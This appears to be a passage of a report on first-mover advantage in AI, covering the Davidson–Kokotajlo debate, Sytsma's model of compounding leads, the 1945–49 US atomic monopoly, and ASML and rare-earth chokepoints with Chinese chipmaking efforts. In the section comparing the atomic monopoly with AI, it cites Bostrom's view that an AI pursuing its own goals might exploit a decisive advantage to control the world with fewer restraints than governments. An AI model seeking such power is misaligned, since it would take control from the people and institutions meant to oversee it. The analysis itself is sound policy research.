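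Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to disagree about how good the late movers' AI would be. Kokotajlo accepted that countries with equally capable AI could copy nearly 100 times faster, but he expected late movers to be several months behind when a few months would make an enormous difference. Davidson granted that Germany might then be too slow, but he thought it could still catch up if AI software eventually stopped improving so quickly and the leader needed many more years to build up its industry. Kokotajlo expected the leader to build faster than that.

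Kokotajlo first made his point about leaks and spying in a 2019 essay. He later reported in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of that essay's key arguments was seriously flawed, but he still relied on the part about leaks in his exchange with Davidson.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about verifying limits on AI development, distinguishes between *calendar lag* and *catch-up time*. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. In the table of the two blocs, both are 0.83 time units. If the smaller bloc can copy, its catch-up time is shorter than its calendar lag, because it doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. Davidson and Kokotajlo were in effect arguing about how much shorter it would be.

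### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could do what he describes for a country. He thinks this is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A company can coordinate better than a country, so it could more easily avoid sales that help its rivals.

The company would first need a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. Before the monopoly ended, it would have to use its advantage in thinking to gain a majority of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. If it failed, its rivals would have comparable AI and more capital. They would build more in the next round, learn more from building it, and probably grow faster from then on.

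World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson takes the capital stock to be about four times that, or $400 trillion. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy half of it. Suppose, though, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can build more of itself, and has nine months left before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

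which is more than everyone else has. Davidson originally bet against such fast doubling, because he estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

He later decided that he had started counting too early. After reaching AGI, the company's AI might improve a great deal in a *software intelligence explosion*, where AI systems speed up progress by improving AI software. The robots would need to double monthly only at the end of that process, when the company had better AI to design them. In the comments he sketched a company with a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps shrinking. Constant monthly doubling would take it to only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion in six months, it would need an average doubling time of about 17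 days. Davidson thought this more plausible than he had before, but would still bet against it.

Other firms could also charge the company heavily for helping it move faster. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could demand a large part of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thought that a company with superhuman AI could probably outbid, buy or outwit such firms. Davidson replied that even going around ASML to its suppliers would take many months, which the company might not have.

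### Three gaps between a leader and a follower

Davidson presents economic growth as a route to a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that wealth might not be enough. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, though he admitted this was more speculative.

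In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a state of competition in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore balance. A large but shrinking lead doesn't count, and a leader could have this advantage without being able to force anyone to do anything.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

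- Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how good each bloc's AI and production methods are.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and energy supply.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. When a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and when it doubles again, sixteenfold.

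The leader begins with a boost that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. From then on, the gaps follow three equations:

yearly change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh), with the last term only when Δz is larger than Δh

yearly change in Δh = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Here Δy is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, Δy equals Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware limits deployment. The other symbols are constants:

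- λx, λz and λh describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that it shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years.
- β is how much a bloc improves its technology by using AI widely and learning from the experience.
- ρ is how much better technology leads to wider use.
- μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware.
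- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment.

### When the lead feeds itself

Even if all three λ's are negative, so that each gap would close on its own, the lead can still grow because the gaps widen one another.

If hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better technology. A technology gap of Δx keeps the deployment gap at about ρ·Δx / |λz|, where the vertical bars mean that one ignores the minus sign. That deployment gap then adds β·ρ·Δx / |λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|·Δx. The lead grows if the addition is larger, which gives the condition for the *deployment loop*:

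β × ρ > λx × λz.

If hardware is scarce, a bloc can only deploy as much AI as it has machines to run. The leader then has to turn its higher income into hardware before it can widen its lead in deployment. The same reasoning gives a condition for the *hardware loop*, when investment responds quickly:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma gives several sets of illustrative values. In the "development flywheel", the gaps would close quickly on their own, but they strongly reinforce one another. In the "stable gap", both effects are weaker.

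| | Development flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.20 each | −0.15 each |
| β, ρ and μ | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 |
| Deployment loop | 0.81 > 0.04, so the lead grows | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the lead grows |
| Hardware loop | 0.09 > 0.02, so the lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, so the lead shrinks |

The flywheel meets both conditions, so a hardware shortage slows the leader without stopping it. The gaps eventually double about once a year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce.

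The gap is stable only while hardware is scarce. Under scarcity, the equations imply that gaps halve about every 32 years, so they look almost constant over Sytsma's 20-year simulations. If hardware became plentiful, the same gaps would start to double about every five years. The follower might welcome cheaper chips because it could use more AI, but the leader would gain more from them.

Slow investment gives the follower more time. When hardware is plentiful, though, slow investment doesn't change whether the technology gap grows and only delays the effect on incomes.

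If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, because better AI helps the leader improve its AI. Since λz is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, a positive λx makes the right-hand side of the deployment condition negative. The left-hand side cannot be negative, so the lead is certain to grow. The same is true of the hardware condition within the ranges he used.

### Four thousand simulated races

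Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the constants at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of the runs, the system was stable and the lead faded. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining 28% were also unstable, but the gap grew more slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made the gaps larger. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one.

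Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. Of the other 82, the hardware loop accounted for 80 and the deployment loop for two. Sytsma explains that the deployment loop usually runs into a hardware shortage before producing so large a gap, and the hardware loop then takes over. According to his summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

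He then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. One response, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

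| Follower's response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is less clear without self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial even at a fivefold gap. There were also only about 80 such runs, so the figure of 92.8% is less precise than it looks.

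Denial failed against self-reinforcing technology partly because its effect was small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx could be as high as 0.50 in these runs. Unless λx started below 0.06, the technology gap kept reinforcing itself even after the follower had done everything the simulation allowed.

Sytsma also changes these constants directly, without asking how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could change them. To deny the leader chips, the follower must control something the leader needs, or have allies who do. In Davidson's scenario, by contrast, the leader and its allies use export controls to stop their technology from spreading. The 92.8% applies only to a follower that still has such control, directly or through allies, after falling far behind.

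### How much the assumptions decide

In his summary, Sytsma says that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", because between 40% and 60% of the runs reached a 100-fold gap, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. This result depends heavily on how he chose λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the draws. In those runs he assumed that a technology gap would reinforce itself, and every one of them was unstable from the start.

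We can estimate the rate for each group from his totals. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx, only 82 (roughly 5%) did. If λx had been positive in one draw in five instead of five in eight, and these rates had stayed the same, about 20% of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap instead of 51%.

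The shares are therefore not probabilities that a real leader would pull away, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. His robustness checks cover the income gap that counts as decisive, capital's share of income and the rate at which capital wears out, but not the range of λx. The finding that 96% of the largest gaps involved self-reinforcing technology also depends partly on how often he assumed it. The difference between 78% and 5% is more informative because those are the results with and without that assumption.

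The runs with a negative λx also rest on guesses. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence about their size for AGI, and these ranges favour the leader. If hardware were always plentiful, about 86% of the draws with a negative λx would still meet the condition for the deployment loop, but in the simulations, scarce hardware kept many of these leads from growing.

Some of the model's simplifications make it harder for the follower to recover. The λ's stay constant, so a follower that is 100 times poorer closes the technology gap at the same proportional rate as one slightly behind. In reality, a larger gap might leave more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that grows without limit in the model might instead level off at a very large size. The model also leaves out alliances and third parties, so a follower can't join with others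 to become the larger bloc, as late movers can in Davidson's argument.

The upper limit for λx comes from a short calculation. AI software now improves at a rate equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times faster, that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by the follower:

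0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.50. This is an estimate of how much faster the leader's technology would improve than the follower's. In the model, however, λx is multiplied by the size of the existing gap. The two are the same only when Δx is 1, which means that the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

Sytsma assumed "for simplicity" that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying. Davidson could not settle this question of diffusion. If half of the extra speed survived, the upper limit would be about 1.05. If none did, the calculation would give no reason to include positive values.

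## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan that August. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Until then, the American government tried to keep other countries from getting the knowledge and uranium they would need to build a bomb. The knowledge is non-rival, so the government could only try to keep it secret. Uranium is rival, and the United States and Britain tried to buy it before anyone else did.

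### Buying up the world's uranium

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that factories must separate from the common form, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Both routes use a lot of ordinary uranium, so a country without uranium could not make a bomb even if it knew how. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which took about 24 tonnes of uranium to produce in a reactor.

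Before the war, people used uranium mainly to colour pottery and glass, and few had looked for it. Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo, was by far the richest known mine, with ore that was 65% uranium oxide or more. At most other mines, 0.03% counted as good. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. By 1947 he had put $37.5 million into an account exempt from the usual audits.

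The Trust was also interested in thorium, a metal slightly more abundant than uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government study from 1946, explains that thorium can't sustain a chain reaction without uranium, but that a country with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to make additional explosive material. Thorium therefore mattered only if some uranium escaped control.

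In a secret letter of December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves reported how much the Trust countries controlled.

| Resource | Share under Trust or British Empire control |
|---|---|
| Uranium output of the countries then producing it | 97% |
| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits that could soon be developed | 60% |
| Large, low-grade uranium deposits that might be developed after ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35% |
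| World thorium supply | about 65% |

The 97% covers only countries that were already mining uranium. Groves estimated a smaller share the further ahead he looked, and he wrote that complete control was impossible. He thought Soviet ores were far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

### Why Groves expected a long monopoly

The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In September 1945 Groves estimated seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. Two months later he told the Senate that it would take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. As late as 1948 he said publicly that the Soviets didn't have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust*, 2014).

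Many physicists expected the monopoly to end sooner. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that another country would need five years to build a bomb. American intelligence estimates fell in between, and in September 1948 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer, less accurate estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew about the uranium purchases, while most of the physicists did not. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage and ruined industry slowed the Soviets most, as Groves had expected. But Groves underestimated the sacrifices Stalin would impose on the country, although Groves's own letter had made an exception for a government that disregarded costs.

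### What the Soviet Union copied

The Soviet Union had a small bomb programme from 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and its spies supplied detailed reports on the Manhattan Project. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that these reports were a trick to make the country waste money, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme. The United States removed that doubt when it bombed Hiroshima and revealed that the bomb worked.

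Stalin set up a crash programme under Beria on 20 August 1945 and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1950, the CIA estimated that up to 460,000 people were working on the programme. Prisoners from the labour camps did much of the manual work.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He described implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with ordinary explosives, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and main dimensions. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design.

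Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets are fairly close. Holloway judges that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, so spying saved them two or three years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said it saved one or two years at most, in an interview recalled in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission also said one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a news report from November 1950. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, and the American official had less reason to, so their agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible.

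Spying didn't save more time because the Soviets still had to build everything. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Pavel Oleynikov, 2000) describes one example. Soviet agents had obtained blueprints of the American plant that separated uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The Soviet version started up in 1948 with 6,200 machines, but at first it produced nothing because bearings failed and uranium compounds clogged the equipment. Even after workers had replaced nearly 5,000 compressors, it could enrich uranium only to 75%, short of the 90% the bomb designers wanted. This failure did not delay the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium.

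A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army also published some of what it knew in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that civilian scientists wanted voters to have the facts, while the military wanted to set the limit on what anyone could say. Groves allowed the army to publish which methods had worked, because he thought newspapers would reveal that anyway, but he withheld the details. Critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who followed it would work out the details.

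The Soviets translated the report with great care. Its first edition mentioned that by-products of fission had almost stopped the big American reactors from running. Somebody deleted that sentence from the next edition. The Russian translation mainly followed the later edition but includes the deleted sentence word for word, so the translators had evidently compared the two editions.

### Where the Soviet uranium came from

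Designs were no use without uranium, and the Soviet Union had very little. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes a large search in 1943 and 1944 that found no new deposits. Almost all the known ore was scattered across Central Asia, and most of it was low-grade. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide.

That month, Soviet physicists dressed as secret police colonels were searching occupied Germany for uranium. American aircraft had bombed the plant that made Germany's uranium metal to keep it out of Soviet hands, but the Soviets still recovered nearly 100 tons of uranium oxide there. Two of the physicists learned that more was stored in a town called Neustadt. They searched the ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone and found more than 100 tons in the last one, in barrels at a leather tannery.

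The teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds. Oleynikov calculates that this was enough for the first Soviet experimental reactor, which started in December 1946, and the first reactor that made plutonium for bombs, which started in June 1948. German specialists also helped, particularly Nikolaus Riehl, whose group worked on turning uranium oxide into pure metal. Mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany later supplied much richer ore than the Soviet Union had at home, and forced labourers worked the poor Soviet deposits.

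Kurchatov thought the captured uranium saved one year. Oleynikov credits German resources as a whole, including people and equipment, with saving up to five. The larger figure seems doubtful, because he reaches roughly that figure by assuming the Soviets would otherwise have needed about ten years, as some Americans forecast, and those forecasts were poor. One can't add the time saved by German uranium to the time saved by spying, because a bomb needs both plutonium and a design, and finishing the design early saves no time if the plutonium isn't ready.

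The attempt to corner uranium slowed the Soviets down, but it failed in the way Groves's own figures had suggested it might. Shinkolobwe was uniquely rich, but it was not the only source of uranium. A late mover could use poorer ore if it was willing to pay far more, and armies could seize uranium that the Trust had not managed to buy.

### A monopoly with very few bombs

One reason the United States did not force its terms on everyone else during its four years as the only nuclear power is that it had hardly any bombs. According to Department of Energy figures, its stockpile was 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Early in 1947, probably none was fully assembled. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) recounts that when President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray".

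Military planners wanted about 400 bombs. The stockpile passed that number in 1951, two years after the monopoly had ended. The first mover had to build up its stockpile over time, just as the late mover did, and for most of its monopoly it didn't have enough bombs to use.

Stalin knew this, because Fuchs had passed on American production figures. Holloway found that Stalin expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb and decided to show that he could not be intimidated. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Some Western officials hoped the bomb would be a "master card" in negotiations, but nobody worked out a clear strategy for winning concessions with it.

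### The Baruch Plan and preventive war

The United States also made a conditional offer to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, based on the Acheson-Lilienthal study. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. It would send inspectors into every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

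The Soviet Union rejected the plan and wanted a ban on the bomb first, with controls afterwards. Its objection was understandable for a late mover. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviets would have opened their country and stopped their own work while the Americans still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have been the only ones who had ever built one. The American worry was just as reasonable, because a ban without inspectors would have depended on trusting Stalin. Holloway doubts that any better offer would have worked. In his view, Stalin feared the American monopoly rather than the bomb itself, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb.

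Others argued for using the monopoly before it ended. In a January 1946 memorandum, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann also favoured threatening or launching a first strike.

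Advocates of preventive war argued that a temporary advantage is worth most before the other side catches up. But an attack in 1946 or 1947 would have caused enormous loss of life, and the United States would have had only about a dozen bombs to use against a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army stood in the middle of Europe. Waiting for a larger arsenal gave the Soviets time to build their own. Moral objections also mattered, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) concluded that the West was not inclined to exploit its opportunity through deliberate attack.

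### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bostrom uses the American monopoly to ask whether a party that gained a decisive strategic advantage would use it. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, and could have tried to turn it into lasting control of the world. Human governments often hold back because they dislike large gambles, have moral scruples, are unsure of their strength, or can't get their own people to cooperate. Bostrom expects that an AI pursuing its own goals might have fewer of these restraints. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners' scruples still matter, but the other restraints could weaken because an owner with very good AI might be surer of winning and need fewer people to agree.

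The American example is only moderate evidence that leaders hold back, because restraint is hard to distinguish from weakness. The behavior of a government with 13 bombs and no plan for using them is a poor guide to what an AI owner would do with an overwhelming lead.

The division between knowledge and materials carries over better to AI. In a study of the bomb's development for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Toby Ord (2022) divides the steps of the plutonium route into things to understand, such as how graphite behaves in a reactor, and things to acquire, such as graphite and uranium. An AI owner similarly needs both algorithms and chips. But theft could help a late mover more with AI than it did with the bomb. Fuchs's sketch was useful only after the Soviets had built reactors and made plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a trained model's parameters has the finished product and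 needs only enough computers to run it.

Nuclear weapons also have a threshold that AI may lack. The Soviet Union didn't need 170 bombs to end the American monopoly, and even a small arsenal can make an attack too dangerous. That is why Winter-Levy could cite North Korea as a country that its far richer rival cannot dominate. It isn't clear that an owner whose AI matched the leader's from four years earlier would be similarly protected.

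The comparison is weakest on how leads grow. The United States built four bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949 by improving its reactors, factories and designs. Its existing bombs did not help make new ones. In Sytsma's model, this would mean that the technology gap did not reinforce itself. The gap narrowed somewhat, since the Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, compared with a four-year delay for the atomic bomb. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a late mover that takes four years to reproduce the leader's first system could be much further behind by then than when it started.

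## Chip-making machines and rare earths: supply chains with few sources

The United States could not corner uranium because other countries also had some. Two supply chains today come closer to the control Groves wanted. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and high-performance electric motors depend on magnets that come mostly from China. Both are *chokepoints*, steps in a supply chain with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. The United States and its allies restrict exports of ASML's machines to slow China's progress, and China has restricted magnet exports in response.

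### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer. *Photolithography* is the step that prints these patterns with light, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Most machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in the better models. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres. They work roughly as follows:

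1. Droplets of molten tin fall through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits 50,000 of them every second. Each droplet becomes a plasma at about 200,000 °C and gives off EUV light.
2. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses and keep the whole light path in a vacuum.
3. The light bounces off the mask, a patterned mirror that carries the design for one layer of the chip.
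4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, where it changes a light-sensitive coating.
5. A moving stage shifts the wafer and the machine prints the next chip. Every layer has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres.
6. Other machines then develop the coating and etch the pattern into the wafer, and the process starts again for the next layer.

Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left, so the source has to be very bright and the mirrors nearly perfect. The mirrors take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

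### Why ASML has no competitor

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but EUV machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019, after billions of euros in spending. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, its rivals in older machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. Each EUV machine now costs around $250 million and has more than 100,000 components. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

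ASML's position depends partly on know-how, which can leak. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. Engineers can also change employers, and their non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce across borders.

The suppliers' skill is harder to acquire. A rival that hired all of ASML's engineers still could not make the mirrors, because those come from the German firm Zeiss, which has its own methods and specialists.

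ASML also has years of experience working with its customers. It shipped early EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers then needed 13 years to reach commercial production. Low and colleagues stress that a machine can make a few working chips under controlled conditions long before it is good enough for a factory, and that closing this gap takes long cooperation between the toolmaker and the chipmakers. Extra spending can speed up the gaining of this experience only so much.

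### From one blocked sale to a ban on repairs

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government blocked a sale in 2019. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on chips and chip-making equipment, including some DUV machines.

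The Dutch government has its own licensing rules for *immersion* DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In September 2024 it extended these rules to two older models that Washington had previously licensed, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. China can still get some immersion machines under these rules.

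The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close this route and stop ASML from servicing immersion machines that Chinese factories already own. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), allies would have 150 days to align their controls before the United States could act alone. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

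Congress has been considering the bill as part of its annual defence package. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three export-control bills to that package. One of them would bar Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the previous generation case by case.

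### What China can make with older machines

Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. An immersion DUV machine can print 28 nm chips in a single exposure. To make newer generations on the same machine, chipmakers use *multipatterning*, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Chinese chipmakers have reached 7 nm this way. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, reached 7 nm in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

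Multipatterning is slow, and each extra step can ruin the chip. If a design needed 30 extra steps and each ruined 2% of the chips, only about 55% (0.98³⁰) would survive. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was charging 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips, and that its *yield*, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, the newspaper reported that the yield on Huawei's main AI chip had doubled to nearly 40%.

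A government that badly wants chips can pay the extra cost, as Stalin did for uranium. But low yields also reduce the number of working chips each machine produces, and spending more can't make up for that while machines are scarce. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so its stock is large but limited.

In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan cautioned that making a few tools is different from making tools that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. According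 to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had finished it early that year. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and is many times the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

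People close to the project told Reuters that it would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes machine parts apart and reassembles them while cameras film their desks. They get a bonus for each part they reassemble. The project also uses parts salvaged from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The main difficulty is optics, because China can't get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

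The prototype is good evidence that Chinese engineers understand how the machine works, but weaker evidence that they could build 50, because it relies on parts salvaged from a limited number of old machines.

Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was made with 90% Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), whereas ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production.

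Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suspected that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said an earlier Chinese DUV machine had also caused excitement, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

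### When China could produce chips in volume

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different things.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, according to Reuters | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | The same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Mass production of its EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
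| UBS, a Swiss bank, according to TNW | High-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues | Chinese immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips at large commercial scale | mid-2030s |
| UBS, according to TNW | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machine | after 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm or better chips at large commercial scale | late 2030s |

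The official target of 2028 is compatible with the sceptical forecast of the late 2030s, because ASML needed 18 years to get from a working prototype to commercial chips. UBS studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production in about 2041. It should be faster, since it knows which approach succeeds and can hire people who have already done the work. AI might also shorten the design work, though engineers would still have to wait for mirrors and test them in a factory.

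The forecasts for DUV disagree more seriously. Low and colleagues published their mid-2030s forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, treated that news as an embarrassment for them. Five untested machines don't refute a forecast about large-scale commercial use, but UBS, writing after the news, expects volume manufacturing several years earlier. It now seems quite possible that the mid-2030s forecast is too late.

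American forecasts also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, which is a reason to be wary of confident estimates that a rival is far behind. But the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with one test, whereas a first Chinese EUV chip would change little until millions more had been made.

### Smuggling

A late mover that can't make advanced chips can try to buy them illegally. This is much easier than smuggling an EUV machine, which weighs 180 tons. A server full of AI chips fits on a pallet, and a dealer in a third country can buy it legally and ship it to the late mover.

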